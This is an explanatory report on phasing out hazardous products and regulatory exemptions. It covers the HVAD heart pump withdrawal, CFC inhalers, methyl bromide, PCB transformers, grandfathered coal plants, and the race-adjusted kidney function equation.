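Six patients told ProPublica that they first learned of the withdrawal from social media or the news. Medtronic said it had confirmed that 90 percent of US patients received its letter. The interviews don't show how common these problems were, but they show that a support programme can fail to reach some of the patients it is meant to help.

Engineers also had to keep investigating the pump after sales ended. They found a faulty weld that could produce symptoms resembling a clot, and groups of pumps that were more likely to fail to restart. In the worst group, of 174 pumps, the chance of a delayed or failed restart within three years was 31.3 percent, compared with 0.4 percent for most HVADs. Doctors can now give patients with pumps from that group very different advice about replacing them than they would give most HVAD patients.

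Medtronic also developed controller software that uses a different method to try to restart a stopped pump. No regulator has approved it, so doctors may use it only in some countries and only after a standard controller has failed. Medtronic reports that by June 2025 the software had restarted 33 pumps in 42 attempts. At least four of the other nine patients died.

Even with this work, the old pumps continued to harm patients. By January 2026, Medtronic had counted 296 delayed or failed restarts and 73 related deaths since the pump's introduction, up from 106 complaints and 14 deaths reported in 2021. Better reporting may explain part of the increase.

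Medtronic's *Q4 FY22 Financial Statements* (2022) record $366 million in charges for commitments arising from the HVAD's withdrawal, including customer support and restructuring. That is more than two and a half times the $141 million the pump brought in during its last full financial year. Medtronic could absorb the loss, but a small company whose only product was the pump might have gone bankrupt and left patients without parts.

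### Children

The HeartMate 3 is larger than the HVAD, weighing 200 grams rather than 160, and is harder to fit into a child's chest. *Use of Intracorporeal Durable LVAD Support in Children Using HVAD or HeartMate* (Schweiger, Hussein and colleagues, 2023) covers 142 patients under 19 in a European registry. All 13 children weighing 10 to 20 kg had received an HVAD, and the lightest child with a HeartMate 3 weighed 32 kg.

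The rule against new implants removed a pump that often had no equivalent for small children. An implanted pump can let a child wait at home for a donor heart. In the study, 69 percent of the children went home with their pumps, compared with around 40 percent of children on heart pumps of all kinds. Medtronic's notice included a general exception for urgent cases but no separate provision for children.

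Surgeons have since found ways to fit the HeartMate 3 into smaller chests, for example by opening the spaces around the heart and lungs. An American network has reported an implant in a child weighing 19 kg. Schweiger and colleagues found no significant difference in survival between the two pumps, but only 24 of their patients had the HeartMate 3, and most were teenagers. They also could not count children who went without an implanted pump because the HeartMate 3 was too big.

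### The patients who remain

The number of people relying on an HVAD fell from about 4,000 in June 2021 to about 3,500 a year later. Medtronic counted 1,734 in early 2024, including a few with a related pump, and its *HVAD™ performance tracker* lists 1,023 in January 2026. These counts come from hospitals and do not show how much of the decline is due to deaths rather than transplants or a switch to a different pump. If the number keeps falling by about a quarter a year, as it has recently, roughly 230 people will still have an HVAD in early 2031.

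Medtronic told doctors in 2021 that patients might need support "for many years", and it still promises continued supplies on its UK support page without giving an end date. An open-ended promise suits a device that some people will need for life, but it guarantees patients no minimum period of support. Some of the supporting technology is already obsolete. In November 2025, Medtronic told clinics in its *Product education briefs* that it no longer supported older HVAD monitors, which lack current data security, and that its website would reject pump data downloaded from them.

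## CFC inhalers: exemptions that ended once substitutes were ready

Surgeons could already implant a better heart pump when Medtronic stopped selling the HVAD, but in the early 1990s most people with asthma had no such alternative to inhalers propelled by chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer. Governments therefore exempted inhalers from a worldwide ban on CFCs until companies had developed replacements, and then ended sales to everyone on a fixed date.

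### Why inhalers used CFCs

Companies began selling CFCs in the early 1930s to replace hazardous refrigerants such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide. CFCs also worked well as solvents and as propellants in spray cans. They are very stable near the ground, which made them useful but also lets them survive long enough to drift into the stratosphere, the layer that begins 10 to 16 km up. Strong ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone without being used up, so it can go on to destroy more. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes skin cancer and cataracts.

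A metered-dose inhaler is a small pressurised canister that sprays a measured dose of a drug into the mouth. The most widely used drug is albuterol (salbutamol outside the US), which quickly opens the airways during an asthma attack. It also treats chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a group of lung diseases that mostly affect smokers. According to the FDA's *Use of Ozone-Depleting Substances; Removal of Essential-Use Designations* (2005), each albuterol inhaler held about 21 grams of CFCs. Patients immediately exhaled nearly all of the CFCs, whereas PCBs can stay sealed in a transformer for decades.

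A patient with a CFC inhaler got all of the benefit, while the ozone damage was spread across the world and over many years. Patients therefore had almost no personal reason to pay more for an ozone-safe inhaler, so the switch depended on governments.

### How the exemption worked

The US banned CFC propellants in most products in 1978 but exempted five uses it listed as essential, including the type of inhaler used for albuterol. The rule let the FDA add uses to the list but gave it no way to remove them. The agency added several, the last in 1996, and did not write a removal procedure until 2002.

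In 1992 the member states of the Montreal Protocol agreed that developed countries would stop producing and importing CFCs by 1 January 1996, except for uses that the members agreed were essential. Under Decision IV/25, an essential use must be necessary and have no acceptable alternative. The decision allows more of the chemical to be made for that use only if users have taken every economically feasible step to reduce use and emissions, and existing or recycled stocks are insufficient.

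The procedure had four steps:

1. A government nominated the use and the quantity it wanted, at least nine months before the members' annual meeting.
2. The treaty's expert body, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, examined the alternatives, the stocks and how long the need would last. It also considered which existing exemptions should end.
3. The member states decided. They could do so by a two-thirds vote, but up to 2005 they had always reached consensus.
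4. The government allocated the approved quantity to manufacturers.

Each exemption lasted one year, so a government that wanted more CFCs had to justify them again. The named-patient exception for co-proxamol, by contrast, continued unless someone acted to end it. The members also gradually made renewal harder. From 2005, a developed country could get another exemption only if it had an action plan that included a date for ending its requests for CFCs for albuterol inhalers.

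### When is a substitute ready?

The FDA's 2002 rule set four conditions for ending an exemption:

- **The product.** An alternative must contain the same active drug, treat the same condition by the same route, and be about as convenient.
- **Supply.** Manufacturers must have, or be about to have, enough capacity to meet patients' needs.
- **Experience.** There must be adequate data on how the alternative has performed in ordinary use in the US.
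- **Patients.** The alternatives must adequately serve the people who medically needed the old product.

The FDA required only one alternative if it had approved a single CFC brand of a drug, but at least two if it had approved two or more brands, as with albuterol.

The first CFC-free albuterol inhaler, Proventil HFA, went on sale in the US in late 1996. Its propellant, a hydrofluoroalkane (HFA), does not harm ozone. The second, Ventolin HFA, followed in February 2002. In January 2003, a group of patient and professional organisations petitioned the FDA to end the exemption, and the agency did so in an April 2005 rule. A third HFA inhaler had reached the market in December 2004, but the FDA did not count it as a substitute because patients had used it for only a few months.

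Some patients told the FDA that the new inhalers sprayed less forcefully or worked less well than CFC inhalers. The agency answered that clinical studies had found the two equally effective, and that clogged mouthpieces probably explained many of the complaints. A more forceful spray can also deliver less of the drug to the lungs, because more of it hits the back of the throat.

Supply was harder to judge. Americans bought about 50 million albuterol inhalers a year, nearly all of them propelled by CFCs. In mid-2004 GlaxoSmithKline, the maker of Ventolin, was producing only about 300,000 HFA inhalers a year at its US plant. GlaxoSmithKline and 3M, which made Proventil HFA, each promised capacity for 30 million by the end of 2005, and both wanted the ban to start then.

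The FDA chose 31 December 2008 instead. The companies had given it no construction schedules or other evidence for their forecasts, and a mistake would have been hard to correct. Under the Clean Air Act, a use of CFCs is either essential or it is not, so the agency believed it could not release old inhalers in an emergency. It also could not give pharmacies a later deadline than manufacturers, so the extra time also let pharmacies sell their stock.

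That caution looks justified. In October 2006, *The Beat* reported that some manufacturers had already stopped making CFC inhalers while the new ones were still scarce (Dooley, 2006). Some companies were reluctant to commit to the new product as long as cheaper inhalers remained on sale. A transition period can thus create a shortage if the old product disappears early, but here manufacturers still had two years to fix it.

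### What the switch cost patients

The new inhalers were much more expensive. In the first half of 2004, the average retail price was about $13.50 for a generic CFC inhaler and $39.50 for an HFA inhaler. Generics made up about 96 percent of albuterol sales, but patents kept generic HFA inhalers off the market. Many people asked the FDA to wait until the patents expired before ending the exemption.

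The agency refused. It predicted that an uninsured patient would pay about $95 more a year and that sales would fall by 1 or 2 percent, but it did not expect people to go without necessary treatment. It thought some might just keep fewer spare inhalers at home. The FDA also relied on the companies to help poorer patients, including with 2 million free samples a year from GlaxoSmithKline and at least 3 million coupons worth $10 each. One critic calculated that GlaxoSmithKline's main assistance programme reached only about 1.4 percent of the uninsured people who needed albuterol. The company also promised not to raise its price before the end of 2007, but that promise expired a year before patients lost the cheaper alternative.

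The best evidence on how patients responded comes from people with private insurance. *A double-edged sword* (Jena, 2014) followed employees of 40 US companies and their families from 2004 to 2010. Patients switched to HFA inhalers gradually after the 2005 announcement, rather than suddenly when the ban began. Those whose insurance charged much more for branded drugs switched later and used less albuterol afterwards.

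The final results covered 109,428 adults and 37,281 children with asthma. The average patient's share of the cost rose from $13.60 per prescription in 2004 to $25.00 just after the ban, then fell to $21.00 by the end of 2010. Each $10 increase lowered use by an estimated 0.92 percentage points among adults (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.39) and 0.54 among children (0.24 to 0.84). The full rise of $11.40 would therefore have lowered use by about 1 point in adults and 0.6 in children. The researchers found no effect on asthma-related hospital admissions, emergency visits or outpatient visits.

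A second study, *Impact of Copayment Changes on Children’s Albuterol Inhaler Use and Costs* (Galbraith, Fung and colleagues, 2016), included a comparison group. It examined children aged 4 to 17 at four insurers, two that charged families more for the new inhalers and two that kept the old generic charge. Monthly costs per child using albuterol rose by $6.11 in the first group and $0.36 in the second, but the change in use did not differ between the groups.

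In a commentary on the study, AcademyHealth points out that albuterol use fell over time in both groups. Without the comparison, the ban might have seemed to cause a decline that was happening anyway. AcademyHealth also suggests that $6 may have been too little to change behaviour, or that parents may skip their own medicine but not their children's.

For insured patients, the switch was a moderate expense with little measurable effect on health. Neither study included people without insurance, who were most exposed to the higher price. Customers paying cash had paid an average of $19 for a generic inhaler and $46 for an HFA one. RAPS's *FDA Ban on CFCs in Asthma Inhalers Raised Costs* notes the researchers' warning that their results might not apply to the uninsured. According to Medical Xpress (2024), buying albuterol in Mexican border towns, where an inhaler could cost as little as $3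 to $5, became common after the ban. Those inhalers were generally comparable to American ones, though some might have delivered a slightly different dose.

High prices also lasted longer than the FDA had assumed. It had modelled generic HFA inhalers arriving in 2010 or, at the latest, after the last patent expired in December 2017. The FDA approved the first one in 2020.

### Was it worth the price?

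Even in the 2017 scenario, the FDA expected Americans to spend an extra $6.2 billion to $8.3 billion, depending on how it discounted future spending, to avoid about 10,800 tonnes of CFC emissions. That is roughly $570,000 to $770,000 per tonne. Much of this money was a transfer to drug companies, since the propellant alone did not explain why the new inhalers cost three times as much. The editors of *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted in OINDPnews' *JAMA Internal Medicine articles on the impact of the CFC to HFA* (2015), thought the change had undeniably benefited the industry but that its ecological benefits were unclear.

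The ban's direct benefit to the ozone layer was small. US albuterol inhalers released about 1,200 tonnes of CFCs a year, around 0.1 percent of world consumption in 1986. The FDA could not estimate how many skin cancers the ban would prevent.

Two better arguments supported ending the exemption. Companies had spent an estimated $250 million to $400 million developing CFC-free inhalers, and others would be less willing to invest in replacing harmful chemicals if governments let the old products stay on the market once substitutes existed. The Montreal Protocol also relied largely on voluntary compliance, so a rich country that kept using CFCs to keep inhalers cheaper would have given other countries an excuse to do the same. The US Environmental Protection Agency had estimated that the treaty as a whole would prevent 6 million deaths from skin cancer by 2165, so even a small risk of weakening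 it mattered.

Waiting for generics may not have been possible. Some commenters on the rule thought other countries would soon stop approving American requests for CFCs, and the European plant that supplied them was due to close at the end of 2005. Still, the price increase was foreseeable, and the authorities left it largely to voluntary company programmes. The FDA's test thoroughly covered whether a substitute worked and whether factories could make enough of it, but covered much less well whether everyone could afford it.

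### Primatene Mist: an exemption that ended too early

For albuterol, the FDA had required two alternatives that patients were already using, but it used a weaker test for other drugs. In 2008 it decided to end the exemption for Primatene Mist, an epinephrine (adrenaline) inhaler that Americans could buy without a prescription, because there were "no substantial technical barriers" to making an epinephrine inhaler without CFCs.

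Nobody had done so by the 31 December 2011 deadline. In its consumer notice, *Primatene Mist With Chlorofluorocarbons No Longer Available After Dec. 31, 2011*, the agency told users to see a health professional soon because every remaining inhaler required a prescription. Some probably benefited, since a doctor could check whether their breathing problems were asthma. But the advice was least useful to people who had bought Primatene Mist because they could not easily see a doctor.

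The manufacturer developed an HFA version of Primatene Mist, but the FDA rejected it in 2016, according to OINDPnews' *FDA approves OTC Primatene Mist for mild asthma* (2018). The agency approved it on 7 November 2018 for mild, intermittent asthma in people aged 12 and over. By then, Americans had gone almost seven years without an over-the-counter asthma inhaler.

If an exemption lasts until a substitute is on sale, a manufacturer with no competitors can prolong it by never developing one. The weaker test is meant to prevent this. But a deadline only works as an incentive if the company can meet it, and three years' notice was far too short for this product. The FDA applied the same test when it ended the exemptions for seven more inhaled drugs or combinations between June 2010 and December 2013, according to GAO.

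### Methyl bromide: exemptions for farmers

The Montreal Protocol also covers methyl bromide, a highly toxic gas used to kill pests in soil, buildings and stored goods. Developed countries had to phase it out by 2005 and developing countries by 2015, apart from *critical-use exemptions*. A use qualified as critical if losing methyl bromide would cause significant market disruption and no technically and economically feasible alternative existed, even if the use was not necessary for health or safety.

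That easier test let through very large quantities at first. UNEP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2024) lists more than 140 nominations for 2005, for a total of 18,700 tonnes. The member states approved 16,050 tonnes, of which the US received about 60 percent. The approved amounts then fell steeply:

| Year | Developed countries (tonnes) | Developing countries (tonnes) |
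|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 16,050 | not yet needed |
| 2008 | 6,990 | not yet needed |
| 2011 | 2,343 | not yet needed |
| 2014 | 484 | not yet needed |
| 2017 | 35 | 255 |
| 2023 | 34 | 19 |
| 2024 | 4 | 0 |

Yearly reviews caused much of the decline. Experts compared each request with the previous year's exemption and recommended less where they thought growers could use something else, though they sometimes allowed a little extra to give growers time to switch. Governments also had to submit a plan for ending their critical uses and try to speed up the approval of alternatives, which included other fumigants, steam, heating the soil with sunlight, and growing plants without soil. Plastic sheeting that trapped the gas let growers use smaller doses. In developing countries, projects paid for partly by the treaty's fund helped replace 91.5 percent of earlier controlled use by the 2015 deadline.

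Growers changed more slowly than the table suggests, though, because they could also use up old stocks. American companies held 12,994 tonnes in 2004, more than the US exemption for 2005, and 9,974 tonnes a year later. The experts therefore warn that a smaller exemption does not directly prove that growers had adopted an alternative. They think about 1,000 tonnes of unreported stocks may remain.

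The last users had local reasons for not switching. By 2024 the only request came from Canada, for 2.85 tonnes to treat strawberry plants at a nursery on Prince Edward Island. Growers elsewhere had switched to other fumigants, but the island's government would not allow those fumigants because of the risk to groundwater. Countries submitted the last nomination in 2025 and none in 2026, according to UNEP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2026).

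The treaty exempts methyl bromide used for quarantine or to treat goods shortly before export, so countries have never had to nominate these uses each year. They reported using about 8,000 tonnes this way in 2024, half as much as all the critical uses approved for 2005. Countries may need methyl bromide against some quarantine pests for a long time, but for treatment before export, the panel considers several alternatives safer and at least as effective. Requiring yearly nominations for other uses seems to have helped reduce them, even though the test was lenient.

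### Replacing the replacement

HFA-134a, the propellant that replaced CFCs in inhalers, is the same chemical as HFC-134a. It does not deplete the ozone layer, but it is a powerful greenhouse gas, and countries are now phasing down HFCs under the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol. Inhaler manufacturers therefore have to change propellants again.

By May 2026, one inhaler with a propellant that causes much less warming had gone on sale, a version of the COPD treatment Trixeo Aerosphere sold in the UK. A second company had applied for UK approval of another product, and at least ten companies were developing such inhalers. They can use either of two new propellants, HFC-152a and HFO-1234ze(E), and studies so far have found neither to be toxic. As with albuterol, patients can keep using the old inhalers while companies test new ones, and regulators require evidence for each product. The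 FDA asks for more laboratory studies and clinical trials than its European counterpart.

The main difference between the limits on CFC and HFC inhalers is whether they wait for substitutes. The FDA removed CFC albuterol only after it had found two adequate substitutes. The EU and the US now give inhaler manufacturers shrinking quotas of HFCs, so the supply of propellant falls whether or not a particular drug has a replacement. The EU has promised to review the effect on health care in 2028 and deal with any shortages. The UK has so far exempted inhalers from its limits, and proposed in 2025 to keep the exemption.

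Supply is also less secure than it was for albuterol, when the FDA could count on three factories run by competing companies. A single British company now makes almost all the medical-grade HFC propellant for developed countries. It purifies industrial HFC-134a, which comes from plants that typically cannot run below about 60 percent of capacity, so they merge or close as refrigeration and other industries stop using the chemical. The UNEP panel expects the old propellants to remain available into the early 2030s, but at a higher price, and one major supplier expects limits in places such as Europe from 2030. From 2028 the EU will also restrict exports of products containing HFCs, apparently including inhalers, to countries that have not ratified the Kigali Amendment.

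Over-the-counter users may do better this time. One American company has already patented an epinephrine inhaler that uses HFO-1234ze(E) as its propellant, though it may not be on sale before the old propellant runs short.

Patents could again keep prices high. In much of Africa, South America and Southeast Asia, patients depend on cheap salbutamol inhalers, and even small price increases can put them out of reach. The panel warns that unless the new inhalers cost about the same as the old ones, they may not be viable there until generic propellants arrive. Small local manufacturers may also lack the money and licences to switch. Suppliers in India and China say they will keep making medical-grade HFC-134a for a long time, which could let these patients wait for cheaper versions, an option Americans with CFC inhalers did not have.

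## PCBs: a banned chemical left in existing equipment

Owners of electrical equipment containing polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs) had much easier terms than makers of CFC inhalers, who needed a new exemption every year. When the US banned new PCBs in the 1970s, it let owners keep existing transformers for as long as the equipment worked. Most other countries later agreed to aim for removal by 2025, but most of them appear to have missed that date.

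### What PCBs did

A transformer uses coils of wire around an iron core to change the voltage of electricity. A liquid around the coils carries away their heat and stops current from jumping between parts. Many capacitors, which store electric charge, also need an insulating liquid. Mineral oil works but can catch fire. PCBs insulate well, withstand heat and hardly burn, so they made it safer to put transformers inside office towers, schools and hospitals.

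*Persistent Problem* (Melymuk, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the world produced more than 1.3 million tonnes of PCBs between 1930 and 1993, about half of it for transformers. Manufacturers also put PCBs in paints, building sealants and carbonless copy paper. The US company Monsanto made more than half of the total, and recognised soon after large-scale production began in the 1930s that PCBs were toxic.

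The stability that made PCBs useful also makes them dangerous. They break down very slowly and build up in fat, so animals at the top of the food chain take in the most. Researchers have linked exposure before birth to learning and behavioural problems, and PCBs can also cause cancer and weaken the immune system. They may wipe out more than half of the world's killer whale populations. However, levels in human milk have fallen steadily, according to *Towards the 2025 and 2028 targets on PCB elimination* by Harte (2024), an official at the secretariat of the treaty that covers PCBs.

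PCBs were used in transformers for fire safety because they resist burning. However, a fire that does reach them can produce dioxins and furans, which are also highly toxic and can contaminate the site.

### The American rules

Congress singled out PCBs in the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, and regulations under the Act ended their manufacture and new use in 1979. The Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) allow some existing uses to continue. Its authorisation for transformers covers PCBs "at any concentration", according to the eCFR, and includes servicing. The authorisation sets no fixed term, so in practice the owner decides when a transformer's useful life is over.

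Owners must register and inspect their PCB transformers and follow rules on marking, records, storage and disposal. They can store an out-of-service transformer for reuse only for a limited period and under set conditions, according to J. J. Keller's *Polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs)*. Since October 1985, they have not been allowed to use any PCB transformer that could contaminate food or animal feed, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 761.30 Authorizations* (2010).

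There was a good argument for treating sealed equipment more leniently than other uses. Melymuk and colleagues note that paints, sealants and similar products caused most of the world's PCB emissions up to 1980, though they accounted for only about a quarter of PCB use. An intact transformer releases little, but it has to stay intact until someone disposes of it properly.

### Two international dates

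The Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lasting toxic chemicals, took effect in 2004. It now has 186 members, but the US has never ratified it. The treaty also lets owners keep existing PCB equipment, but it adds targets of ending its use by 2025 and managing the waste safely by 2028. Safe management usually means destroying the PCBs at high temperature.

Until then, members are supposed to allow PCBs only in equipment that does not leak, and never where people produce or process food. In populated areas, including schools and hospitals, they should take reasonable measures against electrical faults that could start a fire.

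A country with PCB transformers still running in 2026 has missed the treaty's 2025 goal but has not necessarily broken the treaty, because it requires only efforts to remove them. Weber (2025), an environmental consultant, sets out the wording in *Action Plan Options and Considerations for Polychlorinated Biphenyls (PCBs) and Polychlorinated Naphthalenes*. By 2025, countries must make "determined efforts" to identify, label and remove equipment that holds more than 5 litres of liquid with over 0.05 percent PCBs, starting with anything above 10 percent. For smaller or less contaminated equipment, they need only "endeavour" to do so.

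### How much is left

By 2020, the latest year covered by official totals, countries had reported disposing of 581,240 tonnes of PCB waste and had listed 639,057 tonnes in inventories, according to the Stockholm Convention's *Progress towards PCB Elimination*. *Reviewing the relevance of dioxin and PCB sources for food*, a review of food contamination, cites an estimate of 14 million tonnes still to be destroyed. This is more than ten times the weight of all the PCBs ever made because it includes contaminated oil and equipment.

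The larger figure is rough but probably closer to the truth. The official totals depend on national reports, and by Harte's figures, 97 of the treaty's 185 members at the time filed none in the 2022 round. Melymuk and colleagues cite a UN assessment that countries had been eliminating about 200,000 tonnes a year since 2000. They would have needed to eliminate about 1 million tonnes a year to finish by 2028.

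No official list of the countries that missed the 2025 date was available at the end of that year. Harte (2025) reports in *Environmentally sound management of remaining PCBs in line with the Stockholm Convention* that the treaty's secretariat was still preparing its next progress report that December. In April 2025, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported a UN estimate that only 30 percent of countries were on track for the two dates. Melymuk and colleagues had given the same figure three years earlier, so the estimate may rest on old data.

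Some countries were far from finished. Eight months before the deadline, a new programme set out to eliminate 8,750 tons of PCBs in Cameroon, Eswatini, Gabon, Madagascar, Nigeria and Uganda, according to the Global Environment Facility's *Accelerating progress with electricity upgrades* (GEF, 2025). The GEF is the fund that helps poorer countries carry out the treaty. By January 2026, one of its projects in Laos had secured national rules on PCB inventories, storage and disposal and equipped a single storage site (GEF, 2026).

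### Why removal is slow

Countries have to find PCB equipment before they can remove it. Melymuk and colleagues found that 72 of the 174 countries that had submitted plans or reports under the treaty had only partial or preliminary inventories. Many of these inventories covered only transformers, or only the public electricity companies, and so may have missed half of all PCB use. Another 23 countries had complete inventories but no means of safe disposal. Only 23 had finished removing their PCB equipment, and all of these except Nepal, Kenya and Micronesia were rich or highly developed.

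A useful inventory requires testing, because PCBs have also contaminated transformers that contain mineral oil. Weber recommends a central national database that records each item's maker, serial number, weight of liquid, PCB content, condition and testing. A country needs an up-to-date inventory and an elimination plan to join the GEF's new funding programme, so countries with the worst records may wait longest for help with removal. The GEF also funds inventories separately.

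Owners may not want an accurate count, since a positive test can leave them with a disposal bill. In Malawi, owners poured the contents of suspect equipment onto the ground before anyone could test it. Transformer shops in the Dominican Republic repeatedly drained contaminated oil and topped up the equipment with clean oil to get below the legal limit, then sold the drained oil to illegal foundries. An inventory works better if owners can afford the disposal it may require.

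Disposal has cost an average of about $5,000 per tonne in GEF projects, including training and other work. The food contamination review uses a range of $1,000 to $5,000 per tonne, which gives a worldwide cost of $14 billion to $70 billion. In one recent funding round, the GEF had less than $1 billion for all the chemicals the treaty covers. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, World Bank vice-president Juergen Voegele said in 2025 that too little was known about how to finance PCB removal on a large scale.

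Even countries with the money may have nowhere to send the waste. Only 41 countries have reported that they can dispose of PCBs themselves. Many others depend on foreign plants with little spare capacity, and the GEF says shipping prices are rising.

Countries also faced no penalty under the treaty for delay. Its members adopted compliance procedures only in 2023, and the committee that applies them first met in November 2025, weeks before the deadline. According to the BRS Conventions' *The Compliance Committee of the Stockholm Convention launches its next phase* (2025), the procedures are meant to help countries comply. Weber advises governments to set their own fines for mishandling PCB equipment and for failing to report on it.

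### Where the PCBs went

Much of the known contamination happened when equipment left service. *Assessment of Perceptions and Cancer Risks of Workers* describes dumped transformers and capacitors in Ethiopia that have leaked badly. Ghana reported that people were using PCB oil in beauty creams and to lubricate sewing machines. In Montenegro, factory workers reportedly washed their hands with the oil.

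Scrap metal also spreads PCBs. Weber describes tests of 21 batches of eggs from around metal plants in several countries. All 21 batches exceeded the EU limit for dioxins and similar compounds. Commercial PCBs were the main cause at most of the plants, which suggests that smelters had taken in poorly cleaned parts from old electrical equipment.

Rich countries have had failures too. When metal prices were high, a German recycling company, Envio, took in transformers that had been in permanent storage in an underground landfill and cleaned them with solvent to recover the metal. *Ten years after* describes a medical programme that has since followed people with high exposure to PCBs from the plant.

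Fires appear to account for a smaller share, at least in Switzerland. *Import, use, and emissions of PCBs in Switzerland from 1930 to 2100* estimates that fires released at most 4 tonnes of PCBs a year, at their peak in 1975. By comparison, 11 tonnes a year were passing through shredders in 2000, inside small capacitors in electronic waste. This evidence doesn't show how often transformers leak while in use, but it does show that permission to keep equipment needs to come with a reliable way of collecting it afterwards.

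### What a fixed end date changed

Canada and Czechia set legal deadlines for removing PCB equipment, while the US did not. Melymuk and colleagues compared the amounts of pure PCBs left in each:

| Place | Earlier stock (tonnes) | Later stock (tonnes) | Deadline for the most contaminated equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto | 424 (2006) | 0.8 (2016) | 2009 |
| Czechia | 460 (2005) | 2.8 (2016) | 2010 |
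| US, registered transformers only | about 770 (2006) | about 770 (2020) | None |

Canada's 2008 regulations set deadlines for ending PCB use, especially in schools, hospitals and similar places. Inspectors checked 44 companies in 2015 and found 89 percent compliance. By 2016, the number of sites in Toronto with PCBs had fallen from 455 to 7, and only about 40 grams of pure PCBs were still in use.

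Czechia had to meet an EU deadline and removed the most contaminated equipment first. The recorded weight of contaminated material doubled between 2005 and 2016 because later inventories were more thorough, but the estimated amount of pure PCBs fell by about 99 percent. The 2016 estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 0.3 to 62 tonnes, though even 62 tonnes would be a fall of more than 80 percent.

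The American figures are much less reliable. Melymuk and colleagues report a fall of about 3 percent, but owners do not have to tell the EPA when they remove a transformer, so the register may still list many that are gone. The register also omitted many transformers, listing 20,130 between 1998 and 2018, while disposal records for the same years show more than 180,000. The researchers also had to guess PCB concentrations from the date of registration. Americans have clearly removed a great deal of PCB equipment, but nobody knows how much is left.

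The deadlines probably made a large difference in Canada and Czechia, but it also helped that both countries kept better inventories than the US and had the means to destroy the waste. Many poorer countries now have a deadline but lack good inventories and the means to destroy the waste.

### The case for grandfathering, and against it

Three arguments favour exempting existing equipment from a new rule. Owners invested under the old rules, so changing them midway seems unfair. Building pollution controls into new equipment is also usually cheaper than adding them to old equipment. And an exemption makes a law easier to pass, because the people with the most to lose have less reason to oppose it. Hsu (2006) recounts the first two arguments in *What's Old Is New*, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes the third.

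The main objection is that owners will keep old equipment longer. Suppose an old power plant costs $60 million a year to run, while a new one would cost $55 million, including construction, so the owner replaces the old plant. Then suppose the government requires pollution controls costing $10 million a year, but only on new plants. The new plant would cost $65 million, so the owner keeps the old one. If both plants needed the controls, the old one would cost at least $70 million, and the owner would replace it.

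When the US Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, it exempted existing coal plants from pollution controls that new plants had to install. A plant could lose its exemption if its owner substantially modified it, which led to long disputes over what counted as a modification. The government was still suing companies in 2006. Hsu argues that the exemption encouraged "rent-seeking", meaning that companies put effort into protecting a legal advantage instead of producing anything better.

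Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on coal boilers in *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler*. New boilers needed expensive controls on sulphur dioxide, a gas that damages the lungs and causes acid rain. State rules for existing boilers varied, so the federal exemption was worth more to some owners than to others. Using a new dataset of those state rules, the researchers found that the exemption made grandfathered boilers less likely to retire. One of the researchers, Richard Revesz, had already criticised the policy in The Regulatory Review's *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act* (2016), but the result is what the economic argument predicts.

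Most of the extra pollution, though, probably came from coal plants that would have stayed open anyway but could have been much cleaner, rather than from plants staying open longer. The consultancy Synapse estimated in 1998 that existing coal plants were avoiding about $9 billion a year in pollution-control costs. According to its report *Grandfathering and Environmental Comparability* (1998), holding them to the standards for new plants would have cut emissions of sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides by roughly 75 percent without closing many of them.

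That estimate also weakens the fairness argument, because most owners would have had to pay for controls but would have kept their plants. The political argument is harder to test, because nobody can know whether Congress would have passed the law without the exemption. Even if the exemption was necessary in 1977, Congress could have given it an end date.

Unlike a new coal plant, a new transformer does not need expensive controls. It also usually wastes less electricity than an old PCB transformer, and Weber says the savings over its lifetime can be ten times the investment. But a utility has to pay for the new transformer and the disposal of the old one now, while the savings arrive over decades. Keeping the old transformer postpones both bills, and if it leaks, much of the harm falls on other people, whereas HVAD patients who kept their pumps bore the risk themselves.

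The GEF's African programme aims to make replacement easier for utilities. It helps them find disposal plants, and its partners, including the World Bank, plan to write guidance on PCBs into the terms of their funding for electricity grids.

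## The race-adjusted kidney equation: withdrawing a formula and correcting its past effects

The race-adjusted formula for kidney function was easier to withdraw than PCB transformers, which owners have to find, drain and pay someone to destroy. American laboratories only had to change a few numbers in their software. But hospitals had already used the formula's results to decide when thousands of Black patients joined the queue for a transplant, and updating the software did not change those dates. In 2023 the national transplant network ordered hospitals to correct them.

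The formula was a short equation, not AI. Anyone could work it out on a calculator, and it included a fixed multiplier for patients recorded as Black.

### What the equation estimated

Healthy kidneys filter waste out of the blood. How fast they do this is difficult to measure directly, so laboratories estimate it from the patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up as the kidneys fail. The result is the *estimated glomerular filtration rate*, or eGFR, in millilitres per minute. *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate* (Poff, 2022), a briefing for the transplant network's board, gives the usual scale. A normal result for adults under 60 is above 90. A result below 60 for more than three months indicates moderate to severe kidney disease. Patients below 15 eventually need a transplant or dialysis, in which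 a machine or a fluid in the abdomen removes the waste instead.

The first widely used equation dates from 1999. Muscle produces creatinine, and its developers believed that Black people had more muscle on average, so they took the same creatinine level as a sign of healthier kidneys in a Black patient. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) calls the muscle theory a misconception. The 1999 equation raised Black patients' results by about 21 percent, and its 2009 successor raised them by 15.9 percent. Laboratory reports typically included two results, one for Black patients and one for everyone else, and the doctor chose between them.

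Doctors used whichever number they chose to diagnose kidney disease, refer patients to specialists and set drug doses. The 2009 multiplier raised a result of 55, which suggests kidney disease, to 64, which does not. Black Americans are more than three times as likely as white Americans to develop kidney failure, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026). The equation therefore raised the kidney function estimates of the people most likely to need early treatment.

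The transplant rules also use eGFR. A hospital can register a patient for a kidney at any time, but waiting time starts only when eGFR is 20 or lower, or when dialysis begins. Waiting time largely determines who gets the next suitable kidney from a deceased donor, and the average wait is three to five years.

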